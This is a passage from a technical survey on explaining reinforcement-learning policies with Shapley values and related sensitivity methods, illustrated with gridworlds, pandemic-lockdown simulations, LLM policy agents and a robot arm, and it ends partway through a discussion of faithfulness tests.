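The school policy is simple enough to average over the unknown input by hand. A trained network needs a number for every input, so somebody has to decide what it would do without some of them. Beechey and colleagues considered retraining the policy on each subset of inputs, but this would explain a different policy. They also considered putting a placeholder in the empty slots, but the network never learned that the placeholder means "unknown". They chose to average the policy's action probabilities over the states that it visits and that match the known inputs:

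$$v_{\text{behavior}}(C) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\pi(a \mid S) \,\big|\, S_C = s_C\bigr]$$

Here $s$ is the state to explain, $a$ is an action, and $S$ is a state drawn at random from those the policy visits. This average has the smallest expected squared error of any guess based only on the known inputs. Other ways of filling in the unknown inputs give different values when the inputs are correlated.

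This function explains behavior, the first of the framework's three targets. The second is the outcome, meaning the return that the agent goes on to receive:

$$v_{\text{outcome}}(C) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\bigl[G_t \mid S_t = s\bigr]$$

The policy $\mu$ acts on the known inputs alone whenever the agent is in state $s$, using the averaged probabilities above. In every other state it is the original policy with all its inputs. The third target is the prediction, an estimate $\hat v$ of the return by the agent or an observer:

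$$v_{\text{prediction}}(C) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\hat v(S) \,\big|\, S_C = s_C\bigr]$$

Missing information changes what the agent does in the outcome function, whereas in the prediction function the agent acts with full information and only the person or program estimating its return lacks some inputs.

A gridworld, a standard test environment in which an agent moves between squares, shows how much the choice matters. The grid has two columns and four rows. The agent starts in either bottom square, loses 1 point per move and earns 10 for reaching the top row. The left column has a gap above its bottom square, so the best policy goes east from that square and north from everywhere else. The policy's two inputs are the column and the row. Beechey and colleagues calculated the outcome for the bottom right square, and the other two rows of the table follow from the definitions.

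| Target | Neither known | Column known | Row known | Both known | Value for column | Value for row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of going north | 0.86 | 1 | 0.67 | 1 | +0.24 | −0.10 |
| Return received | 6.83 | 7 | 6.50 | 7 | +0.33 | −0.17 |
| Return estimated | 7.71 | 8 | 6.67 | 7 | +0.31 | −1.02 |

Knowing the column is enough to choose the correct move, because the policy goes north everywhere in the right column. Knowing only the row makes a mistake more likely, since the agent might be in the bottom left square, where it should go east. The column therefore matters more for the action and the return. For the value estimate, the row matters three times as much as the column, because it shows that the agent is still far from the goal.

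Inputs can also rank differently by their contributions to behavior and to outcome. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023), the conference paper that introduced the framework, describes another gridworld in which the column contributes more than the row to the probability of the best move in one square. The two contribute equally to the return there, because knowing the column also makes the worst move more likely.

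### What earlier applications got wrong

Before this work, researchers usually applied SHAP, a popular software package for estimating Shapley values, directly to a policy or a value function. In 2023, Beechey and colleagues called these uses "incorrect or incomplete". They illustrated their first objection, which concerns value functions, with a gridworld where the best move is always north. The agent receives a return of 8 from a bottom square whatever it knows about its position. Yet explaining the estimated value of going north gives the row a Shapley value of −0.5 there, because the average estimate over all squares is 8.5.

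In tic-tac-toe, explaining the value estimate instead understates the importance of some squares. An agent that plays perfectly against a perfect opponent always draws, so its value estimate is zero on every board. Every square therefore gets a Shapley value of zero, including the two with which the opponent threatens to win on the next move. The outcome explanation gives those two squares the highest values, because an agent that could not see them might fail to block.

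Shapley values applied to the policy explain its actions, but they don't show whether an input helps the agent do well, as with the arrow in the road-sign example. Software can also introduce an error by treating action numbers as quantities. If left is 0, straight ahead is 1 and right is 2, an even chance of left and right averages to straight ahead. Computing Shapley values for each action's probability avoids this. Stringency levels have a natural order, so the expected level is a reasonable output to explain.

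By 2025, Beechey and colleagues had softened the objection to applying Shapley values to value functions. They now treat this analysis as a valid explanation of predictions, misleading only when people take it for an explanation of what the agent does or achieves. That seems the better position. In a dice game they analyze, a die's Shapley value for the prediction is negative in exactly the states where the best policy rerolls it, so explaining predictions can be informative too.

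The outcome target can understate an input's importance when a policy acts often. Hiding the infection figures from a lockdown policy for a single day would hardly change an epidemic, so the outcome value for infections could be close to zero even if the policy depends on them throughout. The 2023 paper also defines a global version that hides an input in every state. In a gridworld where the best policy goes east from one square and north from the rest, the global version assigns 1.43 to the column and 0.64 to the row. It suits the lockdown question better, but it still fills in the missing input from states that the fully informed policy visits, and a government that never saw its infection figures would probably face larger waves than occur in those states.

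Even correct Shapley values are easy to misinterpret. For the taxi game described earlier, Beechey and colleagues explained in detail why the taxi's vertical position contributed more to the return than its horizontal position. They had accidentally swapped the two values, an error their 2025 paper corrects. Their argument sounded reasonable because it followed only a few of the terms in the Shapley sum.

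The researchers were more careful with the puzzle game Minesweeper. Two unopened squares that hid mines had negative outcome values, and they suspected that seeing a square as unopened makes the agent more likely to open it. They then computed the behavior values for opening each square and found that they were positive, consistent with this hypothesis.

### Cost and learned approximations

The Shapley formula sums over every subset of the inputs, and the number of subsets doubles with each additional input. The lockdown policy for Indian districts has eight inputs and 256 subsets. The 4-by-4 Minesweeper board has 16 inputs and 65,536 subsets, and with about 175,000 states it is near the limit of what Beechey and colleagues could calculate exactly. Thirty-six inputs have about 69 billion subsets. Each subset also requires an average over states. Shapley values for outcomes take even more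 computation, because every combination of a state and a subset defines a slightly different policy, whose return has to come from simulated runs or further learning.

One way out is to sample random orders of the inputs and average the contributions, but the work starts again for every new state and whenever the policy changes. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, train neural networks to estimate the values instead. Their method, FastSVERL, uses two networks to explain behavior. The first receives a state with some inputs masked and learns to predict the policy's action probability by minimizing

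$$\mathbb{E}\,\bigl|\pi(a \mid s) - \hat\pi(a \mid s_C)\bigr|^2.$$

The network cannot predict perfectly, because states that look identical after masking can lead to different actions. Its best prediction is the average of those actions, which is the characteristic function. The masking value causes no trouble because this network, unlike the policy, is trained on inputs that contain it.

The second network outputs the Shapley values of all inputs at once. It relies on the fact that these values are the best additive approximation to the characteristic function, if subsets get suitable weights and the values have the right total. The network minimizes

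$$\mathbb{E}_C\,\Bigl|v(C) - v(\emptyset) - \sum_{i \in C}\hat\phi_i\Bigr|^2,$$

and a final correction spreads any shortfall in the total equally over the inputs. In the school example, knowing either input alone raises the probability of closure by 0.25, so the best fit is 0.25 for each. The total should be 0.75, so the correction adds 0.125 to each and produces the exact answer, 0.375.

For outcomes, a third network estimates the return for any state to explain and any set of known inputs. Beechey and Şimşek prove that optimizing the training objectives for behavior and prediction yields the exact values if the network is flexible enough. They have no such proof for the outcome network.

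They tested the approximations on versions of Mastermind, a game in which the agent guesses a hidden code from clues. The smallest version has 8 inputs and 53 states, so they could calculate the exact values for comparison. Every network's mean squared error fell below 0.01. An error of that size may still be significant, because it corresponds to a typical error of 0.1, about a quarter of the 0.375 in the school example. The average also covers every input in every state, so many values near zero could hide larger errors in the few that matter. Errors in the first network carried over to the ones that learned from it.

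In a separate test on grids of different sizes, the amount of training needed grew with the number of states but hardly at all with the number of inputs. Larger versions of Mastermind only partly fit this pattern, since the number of training updates stayed about the same even as the number of states grew. The networks needed roughly 1.1 to 1.3 million updates for the behavior characteristic function and another 0.7 to 0.8 million for the Shapley values.

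| Inputs | States, at least | Final loss, behavior values | Final loss, outcome values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 43 million | 0.0013 | 0.16 |
| 30 | 3.5 billion | 0.0010 | 0.63 |
| 36 | 280 billion | 0.0019 | 0.76 |

Nobody can calculate the exact values for games of this size, so these losses only measure how well the last network fits the output of the earlier ones. The rising losses for outcomes don't prove that the estimates get worse, because returns are on a larger scale than probabilities and even exact Shapley values leave some loss when inputs interact. The better evidence is a sensible result on a single board from the largest game, where the rows for unused guesses got values of about zero and the most informative recent guesses got the highest values.

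Beechey and Şimşek also found a way to explain behavior without the first network. At each training step, they draw one stored state that matches the known inputs and use the policy's action probability in that state instead of the average. The individual values are noisy, but the noise averages out during training. In the smallest game, this halved the total training time and matched the accuracy of training on the exact characteristic function. It saved little time when explaining outcomes, because estimating returns takes most of the computation.

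This shortcut would be harder to use for a pandemic policy. Many Mastermind boards share the same clue, but two days of an epidemic rarely have exactly the same number of people infected, so there may be no matching state to draw. Beechey and Şimşek call continuous inputs an open challenge and suggest learning a model of the distribution of states, though that model would add its own errors.

Once trained, the explanation networks explain a new state in a single pass, and further training can keep them up to date while the policy is still learning. With only one or two updates per policy update, their errors rose sharply as the policy improved, but with 10 or 50 the errors stayed fairly low. If the agent can't collect new data, the networks can learn from old data reweighted to resemble the current policy's experience, though they were less accurate than with fresh data. The researchers did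 not record computing times, so the savings are known only in training updates.

### Explaining a stand-in for the agent

These methods assume a policy that takes numerical inputs and can be queried many times. Agents built on large language models take text as input and need far more computation to run. A common shortcut is to record an agent's decisions, fit a simpler model that predicts them, and explain the simpler model.

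*Coordinated Pandemic Control with Large Language Model Agents as Policymaking Assistants* (Shi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) did this for a simulated epidemic. Each of five US states had a language-model agent that read pandemic statistics and travel figures and exchanged messages with the other agents. Each agent decided how to spread arrivals from every other state over the next six weeks, without changing the total number of arrivals. In simulations of April to December 2020, infections were 25.7% and deaths 34.0% lower than under the real measures.

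To explain the decisions, the researchers sorted the schedules into three types. A schedule was "strict-first" if it allowed at most 30% of the arrivals in the first two weeks and at least 40% in the last two. The reverse was "relaxed-first", and everything else was "balanced". They trained an ensemble of decision trees to predict whether a schedule would be strict-first. The model's inputs were the numbers of people exposed, infected, recovered and dead in the origin and destination states, the volume of travel, and the identity of the origin state.

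The number of people recovered in the destination state had a large Shapley value, 0.074 for Mississippi and 0.096 for Texas. The volume of travel came next, with 0.026 for Mississippi and 0.014 for Texas. Shi and colleagues concluded that an agent imposes early restrictions when the disease has already spread widely in its state and many travelers are likely to arrive.

These values describe the tree ensemble. They show that recoveries help to predict the agents' decisions, but the agents may have decided on other grounds. Suppose an agent simply became stricter from the fourth planning cycle on. The number of people recovered grows over the epidemic, so a tree could reproduce every decision by checking whether that number is above a threshold. The Shapley values would then attribute the decisions entirely to recoveries and not to the date, because the date is not among the ensemble's inputs.

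The destination's recovered count could be serving as a label for the period. One simulation has six planning cycles, and in each cycle an agent sets schedules for four origin states. Each agent therefore makes 24 decisions, but the recovered count takes only six different values, one per cycle. The agents' written reasoning also focuses on other factors, such as the risk of infection from New Mexico and Virginia in Mississippi's second cycle, although it may not accurately describe how they decided either.

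A stand-in model should at least match the agent's decisions, but the study's methods section does not report how often the tree ensemble did so. Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) made this comparison in *ReShap* for agents that play video games. They recorded 1,000 games per environment, fitted decision trees, linear regressions and logistic regressions to the agents' moves, and measured how often each stand-in chose the same move and how well it played. Decision trees generally did best, and linear regression was weakest in most settings.

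Qian and colleagues also compute Shapley values for the original policy rather than the stand-in, which keeps the two questions separate. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) presents a related method that does the same. Both methods define the policy's output for a partly known state as Beechey and colleagues do.

Agreement can be high for uninteresting reasons. One of the Pac-Man agents in *ReShap* made the same move in every recorded state, so a stand-in that always predicts that move would match it perfectly without using any input. The tree in the calendar example also matches every recorded decision, so perfect agreement would not settle the question about recoveries. Answering that question requires a state in which the date and the recovered count no longer go together. With a language-model agent, a researcher can create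 one by changing only the recovered count in the text the agent reads, then running the agent several times to see whether the schedule changes.

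## When the observed variables move together

It is harder to separate one input from the others in Trott and colleagues' pandemic simulation, because its compartments cannot change one at a time. Deaths and economic output change with them, and the governors' policy receives all of these quantities as inputs.

### Three equations among the inputs

Besides the identity of its state, each governor observes ten quantities: the four compartments, deaths, unemployment, economic output, the federal subsidy, the current stringency level and the level 29 days earlier. Three of the simulator's equations connect eight of them. Per resident, they are

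$$S + I + R + V = 1$$

$$D = 0.02\,R$$

$$P = \kappa\,\bigl[0.6\,(1 - D - 0.1\,I) - U\bigr] + T$$

Here $D$ is the share of people who have died, $U$ the share unemployed, $P$ daily output and $T$ the daily subsidy. A worker produces $\kappa$ (about \$321) per day. The equation for output assumes that 60% of people are of working age and that a tenth of the infected cannot work.

These equations allow different weights to produce the same policy. If we add a number $c_j$ to the weights of all four compartments for level $j$, the score of that level rises by $c_j(S + I + R + V)$, which is always $c_j$. Subtracting $c_j$ from the constant $b_j$ cancels the change. An invented policy with three levels shows how much this can alter a table of weights. Each cell lists the weights for the lenient, middle and strict levels.

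| Input | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Susceptible | −1, 0, +1 | −4, 0, +4 |
| Infected | −6, 0, +6 | −9, 0, +9 |
| Recovered | +2, 0, −2 | −1, 0, +1 |
| Vaccinated | +2, 0, −2 | −1, 0, +1 |
| Constant | 0, 0, 0 | +3, 0, −3 |

Versions A and B choose every level with the same probability on every day of every simulated epidemic. For example, with 80% of people susceptible, 2% infected and 18% recovered, the strict level scores 0.8 + 0.12 − 0.36 = 0.56 in version A and 3.2 + 0.18 + 0.18 − 3 = 0.56 in version B. Yet a reader of version A would report that the policy loosens as recoveries and vaccinations rise, and a reader of version B would report that it tightens.

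The other two equations also allow the weights to change without affecting the policy's behavior. We can add $d_j$ to the weight on deaths and subtract $0.02\,d_j$ from the weight on recoveries, or make a matching set of changes to the weights on output, deaths, infections, unemployment and the subsidy. Each of the three equations leaves ten numbers free, one for each stringency level, so 30 numbers in the governors' table are arbitrary. Statisticians call such weights non-identifiable, because no amount of data on the policy's behavior could determine them.

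Training doesn't determine the individual weights either. A plain gradient step changes a level's weights in proportion to the inputs the policy has observed, so it never moves them in a direction that has no effect on the scores. The arbitrary part of each weight therefore stays at its random starting value. Optimizers that rescale the steps for each weight do shift it, but not toward a meaningful value. Averaging over 10 runs, as Trott and colleagues did, shrinks the random starting part only by a factor of about three.

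This argument requires that the policy receive all the figures for the same day, and that any rescaling of the per-resident figures be linear and the same for every state. Raw counts would also work, because each state's own constants can account for its population size. Capping large values, or dividing each state's figures by that state's own standard deviations, would make the equivalence inexact. The derivation keeps vaccinated people separate, as the paper's equations do, although the paper's main text describes them as moving into the recovered compartment.

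### Contrasts between compartments

The policy's behavior does determine what happens when people move from one compartment to another. If a share $\delta$ of the population moves from susceptible to recovered, deaths rise by $0.02\,\delta$ and output falls by $0.012\,\kappa\,\delta$. With unemployment and the subsidy unchanged, the score of level $j$ changes by

$$\delta\,\bigl(W_{Rj} - W_{Sj} + 0.02\,W_{Dj} - 0.012\,\kappa\,W_{Pj}\bigr).$$

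None of the rewritings above changes this expression. In the three-level example, which has no weights on deaths or output, it equals $+3\delta$, 0 and $-3\delta$ in both versions, so both versions loosen as people move from susceptible to recovered. The same calculation works for the other moves.

| People move from | To | Change in the score of level $j$, per unit share |
|---|---|---|
| susceptible | infected | $W_{Ij} - W_{Sj} - 0.06\,\kappa\,W_{Pj}$ |
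| infected | recovered | $W_{Rj} - W_{Ij} + 0.02\,W_{Dj} + 0.048\,\kappa\,W_{Pj}$ |
| susceptible | recovered | $W_{Rj} - W_{Sj} + 0.02\,W_{Dj} - 0.012\,\kappa\,W_{Pj}$ |
| susceptible | vaccinated | $W_{Vj} - W_{Sj}$ |

Most of the published interpretation still holds after this translation. The weights on susceptible people favor strict levels and those on recovered and vaccinated people favor lenient ones, so the difference between them also favors lenient levels, unless the terms for deaths and output outweigh it, and those terms don't arise for vaccination.

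The effect of infections is less clear. Each new infection raises the number of infected people and lowers the number of susceptible people. Higher values of both inputs favor strict levels, so the signs of the weights alone don't show whether an infection makes the policy stricter. That depends on which of the two weights rises more steeply across the levels, and on the weight for output. Trott and colleagues write that successful policies respond strongly to rises in infections. This is plausible, but the evidence has to come from the contrast between the weights, not from the infection weights alone.

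Neural networks have the same problem. Automatic differentiation gives the exact slope for recoveries with the susceptible share held fixed, but this slope points toward populations that add up to more than 100%. Training gave the network no feedback there, so the slope may be an accident. The useful quantity is the slope along a direction that the epidemic can take. For a move from susceptible to recovered, it is

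$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial R} - \frac{\partial f}{\partial S} + 0.02\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial D} - 0.012\,\kappa\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial P}.$$

The backward pass already supplies all four derivatives, so computing this takes almost no extra work.

### Vaccination as a calendar

Once vaccinations start, the fixed daily doses make the vaccinated share a straight line in time:

$$V_t = 0.003\,(t - T_0)$$

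Here $t$ counts days and $T_0$ is January 12, 2021, the last day without vaccines. By April 30, 2021, when the published analysis ends, the vaccinated share is about 32% in every state, regardless of what the governors have done. A governor that relaxes restrictions because many people are vaccinated would therefore behave identically to one that relaxes them because January is long past.

After the starting date, one more day changes the score of level $j$ by

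$$W_{\text{time},j} + 0.003\,(W_{Vj} - W_{Sj}),$$

apart from the effects of the epidemic itself. Only this sum affects behavior. Data from after January can't show how much of it belongs to vaccination. The months before vaccination do help, because elapsed time increases while the vaccinated share stays at zero. But this works only because a log-linear policy has to respond to time in the same way all year. A neural network can ignore the date until January and respond to it afterward, so even the earlier months would not separate the two inputs.

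For the log-linear policy, the separation is also less informative than it looks. Suppose the best plan in this simulation is to start relaxing in mid-January for reasons unrelated to immunity. The weight on elapsed time cannot produce a change of slope in January, but the weight on vaccination can, so training would make the policy use vaccination as a timer. Trott and colleagues regarded the strong response to elapsed time as a possible defect, and the response to vaccinations they highlight in their abstract deserves the same suspicion.

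This assumes that vaccination enters as a share and time as a plain count of days, possibly rescaled. With raw counts of vaccinated people, the line would be steeper in California than in Wyoming, so comparing states would help separate vaccination from time. The form of the time input is uncertain because the equation listing the governors' inputs omits time, while the plot of the weights includes "time elapsed".

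### Three ways to change one input

The analyst decides what happens to the other inputs when one changes. The three common choices are to hold the others fixed, let them follow their usual correlations, or let them change as the environment would change them.

For a policy that adds up the effects of its inputs, following the correlations gives the slope

$$\sum_m \frac{\partial f}{\partial o_m}\,\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(o_m, o_k)}{\operatorname{Var}(o_k)},$$

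where each fraction is the average change in input $m$ that accompanies a unit change in input $k$, if the relationship is linear. The lockdown policy from the discussion of variance shares raised stringency by 0.1 for each percentage point infected and lowered it by 0.01 for each point vaccinated. The standard deviations were 1 and 30 points. Now suppose that the two inputs have a correlation of −0.6. Days with one more point infected then have, on average, 18 fewer points vaccinated, and the level is higher by 0.1 + 0.18 = 0.28. Suppose also that the correlation arises entirely because vaccination prevents infections, by 0.02 points for each point vaccinated.

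| Other inputs | Effect of one more point infected | Effect of one more point vaccinated |
|---|---|---|
| stay fixed | +0.10 | −0.010 |
| follow correlations | +0.28 | −0.012 |
| follow causes | +0.10 | −0.012 |

Each of these rows is valid for a different purpose. Holding the other inputs fixed describes the formula, and it is also the right choice for a reporting error. If a health department counts 10,000 recoveries twice, only the recovered count rises, so the policy does receive an unrealistic input. Following correlations describes what an observer who learns one figure should expect the policy to do. Following causes describes how a vaccination campaign would change the policy's actions, including through lower infections. A table of weights doesn't supply the explainable "causal factors for policy decisions" that Salesforce listed among the requirements for using AI in public policy.

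The rows can differ greatly, as the infection column shows. A statement such as "stringency rises by 0.28 per point infected" would badly mislead someone who wanted to know the effect of a sudden outbreak, in which the vaccinated share does not change.

### Dividing credit between duplicate inputs

Shapley values require the same decision, because computing them involves filling in inputs that are treated as unknown. Suppose a government closes schools exactly when infections are high and doesn't use the vaccination figure. Infections are high half the time, and vaccination is low on exactly those days. On a closing day, the probability of closure is 1, compared with an average of 0.5, so the two inputs share the difference of 0.5.

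The marginal Shapley value fills in an unknown input from its overall distribution. When only low vaccination is known, it still treats infections as high half the time, so the expected probability stays at 0.5. Vaccination therefore gets 0 and infections get 0.5. The conditional Shapley value fills in the unknown input from days that match the known one. Low vaccination then implies high infections, which raises the probability to 1. Whichever input comes first contributes 0.5 and the other adds nothing, so averaging over the two orders gives each 0.25.

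The conditional value therefore gives credit to an input that the policy's formula ignores. This doesn't violate the nullity axiom, which applies to inputs that never change the characteristic function, because learning about vaccination does change it. But the value of 0.25 doesn't mean that the policy uses the vaccination figure.

The marginal value has the opposite weakness. Three different rules would produce the same closures on every day that occurs.

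| The policy closes schools if | Marginal: infections | Marginal: vaccination | Conditional: infections | Conditional: vaccination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| infections are high | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| vaccination is low | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| both hold | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The marginal values differ between the rules because computing them involves running the policy on days that never happen, when infections and vaccination are both high or both low. If a neural network has learned nothing about such days, its output for them is arbitrary, and the marginal values depend on that output. The conditional values depend only on behavior that occurs, so they are the same for all three rules.

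Each version has its defenders. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum argued in 2020 for the marginal version on the grounds that setting an input is an intervention on the model, whatever the links between inputs in the world outside. Beechey and colleagues use the conditional version for reinforcement learning because it gives the best prediction of the policy's action from the known inputs. Remman, Strümke and Lekkas (2021), in *Causal versus Marginal Shapley Values for Robotic Lever Manipulation*, favor a causal version that Heskes and colleagues proposed in 2020. It replaces conditioning with an intervention, written with the "do" operator of the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

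$$v(C) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(S) \,\big|\, do(S_C = s_C)\bigr]$$

Here $S$ is a random state, $s$ is the state to explain and $C$ is the set of known inputs. The analyst sets these inputs to their observed values, and only the inputs that they affect respond. Suppose again that the government uses only infections, and that low vaccination causes high infections. Setting vaccination low then leads to a closure, and each input gets 0.25. If a third factor, such as the season, causes both, setting vaccination low does not change infections, so vaccination gets 0. The policy and the data are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from what the analyst believes about the epidemic.

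The marginal version seems the riskiest choice for a public statement about a lockdown policy. It is the right tool for finding out which numbers a formula uses, but when inputs are nearly identical, its answer can depend on days that cannot occur. The conditional version is safer for describing behavior, as long as nobody presents it as a list of the inputs the policy uses.

### Total effects in reinforcement learning

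*Causal Explanation for Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2022) computes a policy's sensitivity to one input while letting the other inputs change as that input affects them. Its main example is a policy that decides how much to water a crop based on humidity, solar radiation and the crop's weight. Humidity affects the watering directly, because the policy observes it, and indirectly, because it affects the crop's weight. Holding the weight fixed would capture only the direct effect.

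The method starts from a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those it affects. The arrows are of three kinds. Some connect inputs on the same day, such as humidity and crop weight, some lead from the inputs to the action, and some connect one day to the next. The analyst supplies the arrows, and a learning algorithm fits a function for each variable to records of the policy in operation:

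$$V_i = f_i(\text{parents of } V_i) + U_i$$

The parents are the variables with arrows pointing to $V_i$, and $U_i$ stands for everything the graph leaves out. Because $U_i$ is simply added, subtracting the fitted function from the observed value recovers it for any particular day. To find the importance of input $i$, Wang and colleagues keep these leftovers fixed, raise the input by $\delta$, let the changes pass along the arrows and compare the new action $a'$ with the original action $a$:

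$$w_i = \frac{|a' - a|}{\delta}$$

Suppose, in invented units, that a crop's weight is half the humidity plus a leftover, and that the policy supplies 100 − 2 × humidity + weight units of water. On a day with humidity 40 and weight 30, the leftover is 10 and the policy supplies 50 units. Raising humidity to 50 raises the weight to 35, so the policy supplies 35 units, and the importance of humidity is 15/10 = 1.5. If the weight were held at 30, the policy would supply 30 units and the importance would be 2. The indirect effect through weight therefore offsets a quarter of the direct effect. In practice, Wang and colleagues average the results for an increase and a decrease.

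The arrows between days allow the same calculation for earlier values, such as the effect of today's humidity on tomorrow's watering. This would be useful for an epidemic, where a governor's decision affects transmission 29 days later and so changes the infection figures the governor then responds to. An analysis of a single day treats those figures as given.

Small changes to an input often leave a discrete action unchanged, so Wang and colleagues also measure how much the policy's estimated return changes. They warn that this can highlight inputs such as crop pests, which reduce the expected harvest but don't affect how much water the policy should supply.

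Wang and colleagues tested their method in simulations of irrigation, Blackjack, collision avoidance and a lunar lander, and report advantages over methods that ignore the causal links. They criticize an earlier causal method for ignoring links between inputs on the same day, because changing one input alone can produce an invalid state.

However, their own method can reintroduce the problem because it also fits the action function to recorded data. If infections and vaccination always move together in the records, the fit cannot show which of them the policy uses. This does no harm when a change to vaccination also changes infections, since the result resembles the recorded days. But changing infections alone leads to states without data, where the fitted function may differ from the policy. Using the policy itself for this step would avoid the mismatch, although the policy's response to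 such states may be arbitrary.

A causal graph also doesn't always determine which compartment shrinks when another grows. Raising the vaccinated share by one point lowers the susceptible share by one point, since only susceptible people get vaccinated. But raising the recovered share could lower either the infected share or the susceptible share. The extra people may have been infected yesterday, or they may have caught the disease months ago and would otherwise still be susceptible. These are different contrasts in the table above, and they can have different signs.

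### A robot arm and a lever

Remman and colleagues compared marginal and causal Shapley values on a policy that controls a small, real robot arm. The arm has to move a lever from a random starting angle to within 0.025 radians (about 1.4 degrees) of a random target angle. The policy observes eight quantities: three joint angles, the gap between the gripper's fingers, the horizontal and vertical distances from the gripper to the lever, and the lever's current and target angles. It outputs movements for the three joints and a command to open or close the gripper.

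The joint angles and the distances contain much of the same information, because the joint angles determine where the gripper is. The marginal method, an algorithm called KernelSHAP, fills in unknown inputs independently of the known ones, so it can combine the joint angles of a raised arm with the distances of a lowered one, a posture no arm could take.

For the causal method, Remman and colleagues specified an order in which inputs can affect one another. The target angle came first, then the joint angles, then the gripper gap and the two distances, and finally the lever's angle. They ran the trained policy 15 times on the real robot and picked three moments to explain, when the arm was pushing, grasping and pulling the lever. They took the values for unknown inputs from the other episodes.

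At all three moments, the causal method generally gave more credit to the joint angles, and KernelSHAP gave more to the distances. During the pull, KernelSHAP gave the two distances over half of its total credit for three of the four actions. The methods differed most on the lever's angle at the moment of grasping, which KernelSHAP ranked highest and the causal method ranked lowest overall.

Remman and colleagues prefer the causal results because these agree better with intuition: the policy moves the joints, and it is difficult to control something without knowing its position. But the joints get extra credit largely because they were placed before the distances in the order, so the extra credit isn't evidence that the policy relies on them more. For the grasp, the KernelSHAP result is the more intuitive one, since the lever's position ought to matter. Remman and colleagues call its low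 causal value curious, and suggest that the causal method assigned some of the lever's credit to inputs earlier in the order.

Their software also forced some false assumptions by requiring a place in the causal order for every input, even the target angle, which has no causal link to the others. They put the target angle first, and its values were about the same under both methods, which suggests that the placement caused little error. The order also implied that the joint angles affect the gap between the gripper's fingers, which isn't necessarily true. The study shows how far the two methods can diverge on a real machine, but it covers only three chosen moments and has no independent record of what the policy uses, so it can't establish which method is more accurate.

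### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to treat inputs that move together as one. In the school example, infections and vaccination receive 0.5 as a pair under all three rules, with either the marginal or the conditional method, but the result no longer separates infections from vaccination. This loss of detail would be severe in the pandemic simulation, where output depends on deaths, infections, unemployment and the subsidy, deaths depend on recoveries, and vaccination follows the calendar. A group that contained every linked input would include nearly everything the governors observe.

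Reporting contrasts keeps more of the detail. For a log-linear policy, we can use the three equations to eliminate the susceptible share, deaths and output from the formula without retraining the policy or changing its behavior. The new weight on recoveries is then exactly the contrast between recovered and susceptible people, and the new weights on infections and vaccinations are the corresponding contrasts. The weight on unemployment becomes $W_{Uj} - \kappa\,W_{Pj}$, which includes the effect of lost output. The resulting statements are more cumbersome, since "more recoveries" becomes "more people recovered instead of susceptible", but unlike the original weights, they accurately describe the policy's behavior.

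Regularizing all the weights also selects one of the equivalent tables, but which one depends on the variables' units. If recoveries and deaths both enter as shares of the population, the penalty assigns over 99.9% of their joint effect to recoveries. If the analyst first rescales both to the same standard deviation, the penalty assigns half to each. A penalty also shrinks the contrasts, so it changes the policy as well as the table.

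When an input is an exact linear combination of others, removing it and retraining loses nothing in principle, since a log-linear policy without it can represent the same behavior. But removing elapsed time would not fully hide the date, because the retrained governors could still infer it from the vaccinated share after January. Removing that share too would hide the progress of vaccination, which a sensible government needs to know.

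Domain randomization, which varies a simulator's parameters during training, would address the cause. Trott and colleagues mention it as a way to make policies more robust. If vaccination began on a different date and ran at a different speed in each training run, the vaccinated share would no longer reveal the date, and a governor could not substitute one for the other. These governors would need more training and would probably score lower on the original timetable. Their weights would also describe a new policy, so they could not show whether the published one responded to vaccinations or to the calendar.

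## Testing whether a sensitivity explanation is right

Two tables of weights for the same governor can suggest opposite responses to vaccination, so even explanations of simple policies need checking. An explanation is faithful if it matches what the policy computes. Researchers check this in several ways, from asking whether the explanation sounds sensible to changing one variable and seeing how the policy responds. Most common checks miss some wrong explanations.

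### Plausible explanations and agreeing methods

The weakest check is whether an explanation makes sense to people who know the task. In *XRL-Bench*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2024) relied on this check for bots in the fighting game Naraka: Bladepoint. They calculated which inputs led the bots to use a special attack. The five most important inputs, which included whether the attack was available, matched human intuition, and the researchers took this as confirmation that the policy was working normally. But people's intuition is about what a good policy should use, and a bot may play well for other reasons. A wrong explanation can also sound right, as when Beechey and colleagues gave a reasonable account of two Shapley values they had accidentally swapped.

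The same case study contains better evidence, because an explanation led to a prediction that could have failed. The bots often failed to follow a basic attack with the special one. In the explanation of one such moment, the main factor was an input that marked the special attack as unavailable. The developers traced this to a programming error that stopped the game from registering the bot as standing on the ground after an attack. Once they fixed the error, the bots learned the combination.

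Agreement between methods is slightly stronger evidence, since comparing them can expose programming mistakes, but methods with similar assumptions tend to make similar errors. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared attributions for 116 internal features of a language model with the effects of changing those features. For a linear model used in part of the study, Shapley values and two other methods gave the same result. All three predicted the size of the effects moderately well (correlation 0.26) but not their direction (−0.05). The linear model's plain weights predicted direction much better (0.41).

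Agreement between training runs doesn't show that a sensitivity explanation is right. If 10 governors trained with different random seeds all appear to relax restrictions as vaccinations rise, training probably produces that pattern reliably. But an analysis program that mixed up the columns for vaccinations and infections would make the same mistake in all 10 runs.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that a method whose attributions always add up to the change in the output automatically passes a test of that sum. Shapley values have this property, so a correct total shows only that the arithmetic is right.

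### Randomizing the network's weights

An explanation of what a network has learned should change when that learning is erased. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues used this idea to test saliency methods for image classifiers. They replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backward, and compared the resulting saliency maps with the original. Some methods produced similar maps for the randomized network, so those maps could not be showing what the network had learned.

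Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, ran this test on agents for Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout, with 1,000 states from each game. They compared five methods that alter parts of the image and record how the agent's output changes:

- Occlusion Sensitivity covers one square patch at a time with a single color.
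- Noise Sensitivity is the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues.
- RISE covers the image with many random masks and averages the results.
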